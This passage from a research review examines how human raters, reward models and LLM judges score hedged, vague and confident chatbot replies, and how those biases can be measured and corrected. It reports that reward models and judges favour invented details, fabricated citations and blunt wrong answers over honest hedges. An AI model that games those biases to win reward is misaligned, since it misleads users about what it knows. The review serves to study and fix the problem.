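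In their first test, the researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which the same person had scored replies to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Forty-four of the 136 involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences.

One participant scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note that the reply could seem either balanced or evasive, and that the score probably depended on which reading came to mind. Raters could read any hedged or non-committal reply in the same two ways. The 44 cases don't show how often a rater's scores vary this much, because the researchers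 picked them for the size of the gap.

The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Some prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings for these differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to one version of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

Less consistent raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average, and excluding the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But a rater who marks nearly everything as very harmful will be consistent almost automatically, so harshness may explain some of the consistency. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting from particular groups. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues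 leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

Random inconsistency would mostly hide a dislike of hedging rather than create one. Suppose raters with a settled view reject the hedged reply 60% of the time, and a fifth of all choices are random. The hedged reply then loses 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58% of comparisons, so the reward model learns a slightly smaller penalty than the raters' settled views imply. Differences in how raters interpret the instructions are a bigger problem. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean decisive will mark down hedges every time, and consistency checks will not reveal that the rater is judging something the developer did not mean to measure.

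### Whose opinions reward models reproduce

A reward model picks up whatever its raters had in common, including views that other people don't share. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with 60 demographic groups, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages with the exponential rule behind the Bradley–Terry model, which gives an answer about 2.7 times the share of one that scores a point lower. The closer these percentages were to a group's real answers, the better the model represented that group.

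Some reward models matched people in general much more closely than others, but the groups they matched best were largely the same (the average correlation between the models' group rankings was 0.67). They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a model which group to answer for made almost no difference.

The ranking may not show that the models share those people's opinions. A reward model whose scores barely differ between answers will produce nearly even percentages, which will resemble the answers of any divided group. Groups with more varied answers could therefore rank high for every such model, whatever their views.

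Elle studied opinions rather than wording, mostly with data gathered in the third quarter of 2024. One test, however, included "unknown" as an answer. It used short stories, such as one about a crime with two suspects, and asked who was responsible. Some stories contained the answer, while in others the right reply was that nobody could know. Two reward models tended to score "unknown" highest, while another never did. Reward models trained on different data can therefore score the same refusal to guess differently, but this test doesn't show whether the raters' backgrounds caused the difference.

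### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare how people from different countries or speakers of different languages rate hedged and plain versions of the same chatbot reply. Rathi and colleagues measured reliance rather than ratings, Movva and colleagues analysed only English conversations, and Tenzer and colleagues asked only Japanese speakers about emails.

*PragAlign* (2026) asked native Chinese and Japanese speakers similar questions, each in their own language, about how appropriate AI-drafted replies to colleagues and professors were. But the study compared three ways of drafting messages that people would send under their own names, so it can't show whether either group would rate a chatbot lower for saying "I think". Rathi and colleagues' bilingual design would suit that question well if participants chose between a hedged and a plain answer in both languages and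 the researchers knew which answers were right.

Developers who save money by asking a language model to predict how raters in each country would choose may get inaccurate predictions. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how people in 90 societies would rate the appropriateness of everyday behaviour in 150 situations, and compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people.

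All four models understated the differences between societies, making them less than half as large as in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour (the average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33). Prompts in the local language helped only modestly. When prompts did not mention a society, three of the four models answered most like they did for the United States.

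## Tests of how reward models score hedged and vague replies

A reward model always gives the same reply the same score, whereas human raters are inconsistent. Researchers can also write replies, add a hedge to a copy of each, and compare the scores across thousands of questions. These tests measure how much reward a chatbot in training would gain or lose by hedging, regardless of what the raters whose judgments trained the reward model intended.

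### A probe with capital cities

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Its developers had trained it on the four datasets in which the researchers counted hedges. The researchers used it to score 183 pairs, each made up of the question "What is the capital of X?" for some country and one of 30 reply openings that chatbots commonly produce, such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings with a strengthener and −1.86 for openings with a hedge.

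The scores follow the same order as the raters' choices in the training data, where plain texts did best and hedged texts worst, but the gaps between scores are much larger than those choices imply. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reply that scores 4.03 should beat one that scores −1.86 about 99.7% of the time. The raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones, a split of at most about 55 to 45.

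The prompts were very narrow, which may explain much of the exaggeration. Every question asked for a capital city, which a chatbot can usually name without hedging. The replies also broke off before naming a city, so none could be right or wrong, and the reward model was scoring sentence fragments although it was trained on complete texts. The probe therefore shows that this model reacted strongly to a few opening words, but not how much a hedge lowers the score of a finished answer.

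### One hedge on right and wrong answers

Fein and colleagues tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer reward models on complete answers. The company Skywork trained three of the newer models in the same way but from different starting language models. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

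For a reward model that is able to do the task, they argue that the scores should follow this order:

direct right answer ≥ hedged right answer ≥ hedged wrong answer ≥ direct wrong answer

The two middle positions matter most. A right answer should score higher than a wrong one however either is worded, so the penalty for hedging should never be large enough to reverse that order. Of two wrong answers, the hedged one should score higher because the reader at least gets a warning.

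The researchers took 27,315 multiple-choice questions from four public test sets covering school maths, exam subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning. Each direct answer was "The answer is" followed by the option, and the hedged version added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the same words. The table gives simple averages over the four sets. Its first column is the second column plus the reported loss of accuracy.

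| Reward model | Right answer beats wrong answer, both direct | Right answer beats wrong answer, only the right one hedged | Wrong answer scores higher with the hedge than without |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters) | 59% | 28% | 5% |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 8 billion) | 76% | 53% | 13% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8 billion) | 73% | 46% | 5% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8 billion) | 75% | 52% | 26% |

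Hedging the right answer cut accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy fell from nearly three in four to less than half because it often scored a blunt wrong answer above a hedged right one. It did this on 73.5% of school maths questions.

The last column would be close to 100% if the models followed the ideal order, and about 50% if they ignored the hedge. All five models averaged well below 50%, so they usually scored a wrong answer higher when it came without a hedge. On school maths, the Llama-based Skywork model favoured the hedged version of a wrong answer in only 0.7% of cases.

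Penalising hedges could be defensible if the penalty shrank on questions where the reward model couldn't identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues tested this by sorting questions according to whether each model had ranked the two direct answers correctly, then comparing its scores for direct and hedged versions of the right answer. The Llama-based Skywork model scored the direct version higher on 98% of the questions where its ranking had been correct and 94% of those where it had been wrong, so its penalty for hedging barely depended on whether it could identify the right answer.

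The AllenAI model shows that this isn't inevitable. On the general-knowledge set, it preferred the direct version of the right answer 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and only 23.5% when it had not. It also gave hedged wrong answers the higher score 62.6% of the time, the only one of 20 cases in which a model favoured them. On school maths, it gave them the higher score 5.6% of the time, so one reward model can treat hedges quite differently depending on the kind of question.

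The OpenAssistant model, which had penalised hedged fragments heavily in the capital-city probe, had the smallest penalty here, at 9.4 points. But it was right only about half the time even when both answers were direct, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Length probably doesn't explain the whole penalty. Padding right answers to school maths problems with about 300 extra words lowered the newer models' accuracy by 8 to 25 points. The hedge adds only seven words, but it lowered their accuracy by 23 to 31 points across the four question sets. The OpenAssistant model favours long answers and still penalised the hedge. The experiment didn't include a strengthener of the same length, such as "I'm completely certain, and I know that", which would have settled the question.

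The experiment also tested only one hedge, and a rather heavy one. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" expresses doubt twice, and people in the Marvin game reacted much more strongly to a double hedge than to "I think it's" alone. Reward models may likewise penalise a light hedge less. And since these are quiz questions with one correct option, the results are weak evidence of how reward models score hedged advice on a career or a rash, where some doubt is almost always warranted.

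### Removing the hedge from the score

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the models without retraining them. Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, called an activation and written h. The final step, the *reward head*, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot means "multiply the matching numbers and add the results". If hedging moves h in a consistent direction, and that direction has a negative weight in w, every hedge lowers the score.

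To find the direction, the researchers collected activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, using questions they had set aside from the test. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

p = (average h of hedged answers − average h of direct answers), scaled to length 1

They then removed from each activation whatever part of it lay along p:

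h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The number α sets how much to remove, and α = 1 removes all of it. Substituting h_new into the formula for the score shows what changes:

new score = old score − α(p · h)(w · p)

Suppose w · p is −0.4, so each unit along the hedge direction lowers the score by 0.4 points. A hedged reply with p · h = 2 loses 0.8 points, and a direct reply with p · h = −1 gains 0.4. Wording alone puts the direct reply 1.2 points ahead, a lead that would win 77% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. Setting α = 1 removes the whole 1.2 points, and any remaining gap comes from other differences between the replies.

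The repair nearly eliminated the average loss of accuracy on hedged right answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer, before | After | Wrong answer scores higher with the hedge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 34% | 46% |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 0.6 billion) | 30.6 | −1.5 | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork (Qwen3, 8 billion) | 23.1 | 1.8 | 13% | 64% |
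| Skywork (Llama, 8 billion) | 27.1 | 0.8 | 5% | 60% |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8 billion) | 22.6 | 0.5 | 26% | 70% |

A negative loss means that the hedge slightly helped. Each model's remaining preference now depended on whether it had ranked the answers correctly. The Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct version of the right answer 65% of the time when it had and 39% of the time when it had not, down from 98% and 94%.

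Ideally, a reward model scores a direct right answer above a hedged one, and before the repair the models nearly always did. After the repair, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged version higher about a third of the time, even on questions it had ranked correctly. Training a chatbot on the repaired scores would therefore do less to discourage hedging, whether the hedge is useful or not. The repair was also less effective on school maths, where the larger Qwen-based Skywork model still scored the direct version higher 61% of the time when it had ranked the answers wrongly.

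To test whether a direction that comes from one stock phrase captures doubt in ordinary replies, the researchers applied the repair to RewardBench 2, whose replies they hadn't written. They looked at the 257 cases in which the repair changed the winner. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each reply expressed from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had preferred it. The new winners averaged 3.29 and the old ones 2.40, so the direction does pick up some natural expressions of doubt, though most replies in both groups expressed fairly little.

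Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, which suggests few side effects but also means that the benchmark barely measures how a model treats hedges. A developer who chose a reward model by leaderboard rank would have picked one that preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged right one more often than not.

Accuracy measures only how often the chosen reply outscores the rejected one, but training uses the scores themselves. In one of the Skywork models, the repair shrank the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies from 20.2 points to 5.2. With the same β (the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model), training would push about a quarter as hard towards everything the reward model favours, including correct and helpful answers. Developers would probably have to choose β again after such a repair.

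Fein and colleagues also tested how reward models score stated confidence. Following an earlier experiment by Leng and colleagues, they added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They measured whether a model favoured high confidence mainly on the questions it got right. The correlation ranged from 0.001 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

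Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation for the larger Qwen-based model from 0.18 to 0.39, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model and from 0.27 to 0.10 for the AllenAI model. In those two models, the preference for confident wording partly reflected real knowledge, and removing the directions discarded both. Removing half (α = 0.5) kept the correlation at 0.35 for the Skywork model and raised it to 0.33 for the AllenAI model. No single setting suits every reward model, and finding the right one for a given model requires questions with known answers.

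The researchers tested mostly tasks with checkable answers and did not train any chatbot on the repaired scores. They note that smaller models, or models trained differently, may encode the same bias along several directions, so that removing one direction would leave some of the bias.

### Treating hedging as one attribute among several

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, took a similar approach but changed the reward head instead of the activations. Their method covers seven attributes of a reply: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence (assertive language), hedging (cautious language), and flattering agreement. Confidence and hedging have separate corrections.

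The scores from the capital-city probe suggest that it is sensible to treat confidence and doubt separately. If they were two ends of one scale, strengtheners should have scored above plain openings, but they scored 3.2 points below. A reward model can give low scores to both "I'm not sure" and "I'm certain", so a single correction that ran from doubt to certainty would make one of the two problems worse.

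For each attribute, the method finds a direction C in the activations that goes with more of that attribute, then changes the weights:

w_new = w − λ × [(w · C) / (C · C)] × C

*BIASREDUCER* also adds a tiny constant to C · C in its formula, only to prevent division by zero. The *BIASREDUCER* edit is closely related to the one by Fein and colleagues. If C has length 1 and λ equals α, then w_new · h equals w · h − α(C · h)(w · C), the same score as removing C from the activation. The two methods therefore change the score in the same way, but they differ in how they find the direction and how much of it they remove.

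For each attribute, Liu and colleagues chose the λ that changed the scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on 13,172 held-out preference pairs within a fixed limit. This limit partly addresses the difficulty with α, but it relies on the preference pairs being right. If the raters marked down useful hedges, an edit that stops the reward model from doing the same would count as a loss of accuracy, and the limit would restrict it.

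The hedging direction is also less well supported than the others. For most attributes, the researchers rewrote replies to have more or less of the attribute, such as confidence, and used the rewrites to set which way the direction pointed. They had no rewrites for hedging, so the method learned that direction only from differences in cautious wording between naturally occurring replies. Hedges in such replies tend to come with refusals and missing answers, so the direction may mix doubt with unhelpfulness. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the answer fixed.

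The method picks which corrections to apply to a new set of replies without knowing which replies people preferred. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and by how much each correction would change the scores, then applies up to four corrections. Average agreement with the preferred replies across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on one benchmark, from 32.8% to 50.8% on a second and from 67.0% to 73.9% on a third.

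These gains are not evidence about hedging in particular. The biggest gain came on a benchmark of 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter, less heavily formatted reply, so corrections for length and formatting could explain it. The third benchmark includes a section on assertiveness, but no benchmark tests hedging in answers known to be correct or incorrect.

Choosing corrections this way could also remove a strong link between scores and an attribute when that link reflects real differences in correctness. If hedged answers in a dataset are wrong more often, a good reward model would give them lower scores, and the method could treat that link as a bias. It can't distinguish such a link from a bias without knowing which answers are right.

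### Vague replies score well

A correction for hedging wouldn't affect the score of a reply that avoids commitment without any words of doubt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models score such replies. It defines vagueness as making many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For example, a specific reply about the benefits of exercise might explain that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while a vague one would mention that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

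The researchers started with 100 research questions about language technology, 78 of them written by people, because such questions call for detail. GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to be broader and shallower. It then rewrote the vague version to go deeper into one aspect at roughly the same length. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that neither reply had an advantage just from being rewritten. They scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on an earlier collection of preference pairs from Skywork.

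The reward models chose the vague reply in about 61% of pairs. Three people judged the same pairs, and the majority chose the vague reply much less often. The reward models' choice differed from the majority's in more than half of the pairs, so they agreed with people about as often as random choice would.

The result is less solid because the three people were the researchers themselves, as the questions needed expert knowledge. They knew what the study was about and could probably recognise the vague version. Their judgements agreed well (85.7% on the researchers' measure), but their shared hypothesis could also explain that agreement.

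Formatting may have helped the vague replies too. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague reply is a series of short points under headings such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", while the specific reply is in ordinary paragraphs. Elsewhere in the study, the models chose the more structured of two replies in 89.5% of pairs. Asking GPT-4o to cover more aspects of a subject seems to encourage it to write lists, so the list format could explain some of the models' apparent preference for vagueness.

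### Why doubt costs points and vagueness doesn't

Reward models punish "I'm not sure" and reward replies that tell the reader almost nothing, partly because a hedge is easy to detect. The same few phrases appear in many replies, and in preference datasets they often accompany a refusal or a missing answer, so a reward model can learn to take points off for the phrase itself. Fein and colleagues could remove most of the penalty by deleting a single direction, which suggests that the models had learned something similarly simple. A vague reply contains no such phrase, only plain statements that are each confident and probably true.

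Another reason, Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, is that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. Suppose a specific reply makes five checkable claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. It will contain at least one mistake 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), while a rater can find no such mistake in a vague reply that makes no checkable claims.

This explanation depends on raters noticing mistakes, but the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of them. If raters notice one mistake in five, they will find fault with the specific reply only about 10% of the time. Vagueness would then have a much smaller advantage, and the specific reply might still score higher because it is more useful. So the explanation works best for expert raters or for subjects where errors are obvious.

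Broad replies may also look thorough. A reader who doesn't know the subject can see that a reply covers eight aspects of it, but can't easily tell that it says nothing substantial about any of them. That would fit Lambert's suggestion about why hurried raters like long answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test these explanations against one another.

Whatever the cause, the two tendencies together mean that a chatbot without an answer scores higher in these tests for a vague reply than for admitting it doesn't know.

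### Searching for biases without a list

The tests so far began with a feature that the researchers already suspected. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built a search that doesn't need a suspected feature to start from. It looks for features that a reward model scores highly but a stronger language model, standing in for human judgement, rates poorly. They applied it to the Llama-based Skywork model that Fein and colleagues tested, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

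The search starts with a topic, such as political opinions or medical advice. Several small language models answer questions on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the scored answers and proposes features that might explain the high scores. To test a proposal, the system rewrites answers to include the feature, changing as little else as possible, and measures two things:

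- the average change in the reward model's score
- how often the judge prefers the version with the feature

The search keeps the features that do best on both counts, generates variations on them and repeats this over several rounds. Across 20 topics, 17 candidates passed a check on held-out questions. Ten of those also passed a final test on new questions, so any single candidate is tentative.

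Several of the 17 candidates concern how authoritative or open a reply sounds, though none is a plain hedge or a plain expression of certainty. On questions about made-up events, one candidate was a claim to have run a search and found something, and another was a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. On political questions, one was an opening promise of objective analysis, and another was a sentence explaining what would change the chatbot's view, which admits that the view might be wrong. If that last candidate is real, the reward model doesn't penalise every admission of fallibility.

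Hedges could be missing from the list even if the reward model penalises them unfairly, because the search keeps only features that the reward model rewards and the judge doesn't. By design, it discards features that the reward model penalises, including those that a good judge might favour. It could have found an unfair penalty on hedges only as a preference for replies with their hedges removed. Wang and colleagues also steered the search towards features that a small edit can add, and they found in a separate test that it rarely proposes features that appear in very few or nearly all of the sampled answers.

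In a follow-up to the search, after seeing the candidate about unsourced quotations, the researchers wrote a broader feature by hand, which covered specific, invented details about an event that never happened. They told the rewriting models to keep the length and tone, and to leave refusals as refusals. The invented details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, which by the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to winning about 93% of comparisons. But the judge preferred the version with invented details only 15.6% of the time.

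The reward model here favoured detail, while those in the vagueness study favoured its absence, but the two studies compared different kinds of replies. Bharadwaj and colleagues set one full answer against another. For the made-up events, the small models' original replies were often admissions such as "I can't verify information on crossplay in Baldur's Gate 3", so the invented details gave the reader something in place of almost nothing. Both results would fit if reward models favour replies that seem to contain a lot of content but have no reliable way of checking it. Such models would give an honest "I can't confirm that" a low score. This shared explanation is a guess, because the two studies used different reward models.

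The search also found that the reward model gave higher scores to replies with three spaces between words, both on political questions and on many but not all other conversational topics. A model whose scores change with spacing may also score a hedged reply differently because the hedge adds a comma or starts the sentence in an unusual way, not because it expresses doubt. It therefore helps to test several hedges on several kinds of question rather than rely on any one score.

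### How far the scores depend on the training data

Two of the models that Fein and colleagues tested, the Llama-based Skywork model and the AllenAI model, both started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and were then trained in different ways on different preference pairs. On the general-knowledge questions, the Skywork model gave the hedged version of a wrong answer the higher score 8.3% of the time, and the AllenAI model did so 62.6% of the time. Because the starting model was the same, the difference must come from the later training, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the other training choices.

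The starting model also has some influence. The three Skywork models had the same training, but hedging a right answer lowered their scores by between 23.1 and 30.6 points.

Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork preference pairs in which neither reply was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected reply vaguer, and kept it marked as rejected. They then trained the four reward models further on 1,000 of these pairs. The share of test pairs in which the models chose the vague reply fell by about 30 percentage points, from roughly 61%, and disagreement with people fell by about 23 points. With only 100 test questions, the true size of the first drop could be anywhere from about 17 to 43 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed.

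Training on a thousand pairs can reverse a reward model's preference for vague replies, so a preference against hedging seems just as open to change. But the same method can't be applied directly to hedging. The researchers could safely mark every vague rewrite as rejected because a vague reply to a research question is nearly always worse than a specific one. The right label for a hedged reply depends on whether the answer is correct, and a developer who hedged every chosen reply would train the reward model to score hedged replies higher even when the doubt is unwarranted.

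## Tests of language models that act as judges

Because paying people to label replies is expensive, especially when the work needs experts, many projects now use a language model to decide which reply in a preference pair counts as chosen. In the usual method, described in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), several language models answer each prompt, a judge model scores or ranks the answers, and the developer stores a good one as chosen and another as rejected. Labels made this way helped to train the open models Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2. If a judge model marks down hedges, a chatbot trained on its labels can learn to drop them even though no human rater objected to one. Researchers also use judge models to grade benchmarks.

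### Adding markers to graded answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to measure this effect. The researchers took the 20 most common hedges and the 20 most common strengtheners from lists that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had compiled from chatbot answers. They instructed GPT-4o to insert one into each answer and change nothing else. People then checked the results and fixed awkward wording.

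One part of EMBER has 2,000 answers to factual questions, which people had already marked right or wrong. Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and decided whether the chatbot's answer was correct. Because the judge had the reference answer, a hedge should not have affected its decision. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

| Judge | No marker | Strengthener | Hedge |
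|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

In the corrected figures in the table, GPT-4 Turbo follows the same pattern as the other models. The researchers describe it as an exception that favoured answers with markers, apparently because their main results swap its figures for right and wrong answers. Their separate results for each source of questions show the swap.

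The smallest judge seems to have treated a hedge almost as an admission of error. It accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and only 13% when they were hedged, but hedging also made it much worse at recognising right answers.

About a fifth of the hedges were heavy ones, either "I cannot provide a definitive answer" or "I cannot say for certain". Another tenth were "seems unlikely" or "not be entirely accurate", which are hard to add to a right answer without casting doubt on it. Part of the penalty may therefore be a reasonable response to odd wording.

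The other part of EMBER is closer to how judges label preference pairs. Judges chose between a right and a wrong reply to each of 823 instructions, without a reference answer. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders, because judges often favour a reply for its position. The table shows how often each judge chose the right reply.

| Judge | Neither reply marked | Right reply strengthened | Right reply hedged | Wrong reply hedged |
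|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

Every judge ranked plain replies above strengthened ones and strengthened ones above hedged ones, as the OpenAssistant reward model did with replies about capital cities. Strengtheners also add words, so extra length can't explain why hedged replies ranked lower than strengthened ones.

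The researchers also measured the *verdict switch rate*, the share of verdicts that changed in either direction. When both replies carried a hedge, the smallest judge's accuracy hardly changed, but 22% of its verdicts did, 10% from right to wrong and 12% from wrong to right. Hedges can therefore make a judge's labels noisier even when they favour neither side.

In these pairs one reply was plainly wrong, so the judge could consider more than tone. The larger Llama 3 model also compared ordinary answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, where both could be right. It chose GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the hedges lowered the score by about 1.6 points, compared with about 0.28 for expressing uncertainty or deflecting in HH-RLHF. The two figures come from different kinds of replies, but hedges seem to affect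 a judge's choice most when the replies are otherwise close in quality.

### Newer judges

All five of EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 500 answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a public test built around common misconceptions, adding phrases such as "It is definitively established that" to the wrong answers and "It is possible that" to the right ones. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) 92.8% and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The paper gives no scores for the same pairs without the added wording, so some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to tone.

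Invented sources misled these judges far more than a confident tone did. When the wrong answer cited a made-up study and the right one cited nothing, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss and 51.0% for Gemma, which is about chance. A chatbot trained on their labels might gain a good deal from citing studies, even invented ones, but little from sounding sure.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of judges on everyday chat in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They took human-labelled pairs of replies from HelpSteer3-Preference and had a language model make the chosen reply less assertive and the rejected one more assertive. The share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3% for o4-mini, 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models fine-tuned to act as judges did worse than most general models,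 and the share for one of them, Prometheus, was 68.4%.

The same test covered reward models, and its results are hard to reconcile with those of Fein and colleagues. The Llama-based Skywork model lost 27 points of accuracy when Fein and colleagues hedged right answers, but only 6.3% of its correct verdicts changed in this test. This may be because the replies in these chats differ more in quality than "The answer is X" and "The answer is Y" do. The researchers also kept only the rewritten pairs on which another judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human label, which removed 149 of the 500 pairs. The filter was meant to catch rewrites that had changed a reply's substance, but it would also discard pairs in which the new tone had changed a strong judge's verdict, so the test probably understates how much tone affects verdicts.

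Accuracy on unaltered pairs poorly predicts how often a change of tone reverses a reward model's verdicts. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 Instruct agreed with people on 84.1% of these pairs, close to Skywork's 86.0%, but the change of tone reversed 20.7% of the Llama-based model's correct verdicts.

### Why a judge might read a hedge as an error

A judge that has no other evidence about which answer is right has some reason to favor unhedged answers over hedged ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2%. If a judge compares one of each, exactly one is right, and their errors are independent, the unhedged answer is right about 73% of the time.

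That reasoning fails when a researcher adds the hedge afterwards, as in EMBER, because the hedge then carries no information about whether the answer is correct. It is also weak across a whole set of answers, since 75.3% of the wrong ones had no hedge. A judge that relies on hedges to find mistakes will miss most of them, and training chatbots on its verdicts would remove the few warnings they give.

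### What the judge is told to look for

A judge asked which reply is correct should ignore hedges, so penalizing them is a bias. If the judge is asked which reply is better, a small penalty on a hedged right answer is reasonable. EMBER's prompt for comparing replies mixes the two questions, with instructions to pick "the best output" and also the correct one.

The simplest change is to warn the judge. EMBER added a sentence saying that markers in the answer "may be deceiving", and separately asked the judge to reason before its verdict. It reports that both changes helped but did not solve the problem, though its figures for reasoning are mixed. In comparisons of two replies, reasoning cut the larger Llama 3 model's loss on hedged correct replies from 16.5 points to 7.7. But when the same model graded GPT-4's correct answers against a reference, reasoning raised its loss from hedging from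 3.0 points to 13.6.

Yin and colleagues found that a warning about assertive phrasing raised gpt-oss's accuracy from 92.4% to 96.0% and Gemma's from 92.8% to 96.4%. Having the judge criticise its own first verdict worked about as well. But the hedged answer was always the right one in their test, so a judge that simply favoured doubt would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the judges became fairer or just biased towards hedging.

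Another option is to ask directly whether a reply's confidence matches its correctness, as the honesty prompt behind UltraFeedback-style labels does. One way to make this exact is to measure the two separately. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several language models rate from 0 to 100 how confident a sentence sounds, using only the wording and ignoring whether the claim is true. A developer who knows the right answers could then score each reply with a standard formula:

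score = 1 − (c − y)²

Here c is the confidence rating as a fraction, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a plain answer sounds 90% confident and a hedged one 40%.

| Reply | Match between confidence and correctness | With one point added for a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Hedged and right | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Hedged and wrong | 0.84 | 0.84 |
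| Plain and wrong | 0.19 | 0.19 |

If a judge scores replies only on how well their confidence matches their correctness, a hedged wrong answer beats a hedged right one. This is a fair measure of honesty but a bad way to choose between replies, and it breaks the ideal order that Fein and colleagues derived. Adding credit for correctness restores the order. An honesty prompt therefore needs to be combined with a judgement of accuracy, and its effect on the final label depends on the weight given to each. UltraFeedback rates each reply from 1 to 5 on four criteria. If a developer averages them, a two-point gap in honesty moves the average by only half a point, and small gaps in helpfulness and accuracy can cancel it.

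### Scoring against a written list

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, go further and split the judgement into many parts. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 separately scored behaviours, one of which is overstating certainty. Their experiments use the 89 that varied most in the replies or that they wanted to adjust. A judge scores each behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum:

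reward = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₈₉s₈₉

Each s is a score and each β is a weight. To set the starting weights, the researchers gave a judge the whole constitution, asked which of several replies best followed it, and fitted weights that reproduced its rankings. This let them compare a general prompt with the list. The constitution discourages flattery, yet with Gemma 3 as the judge, the fitted weight on flattery was positive. The researchers could not have seen this from a single verdict of "best", but with the list they could see the weight and replace it with a penalty. The chatbots they then trained deferred less to users' opinions.

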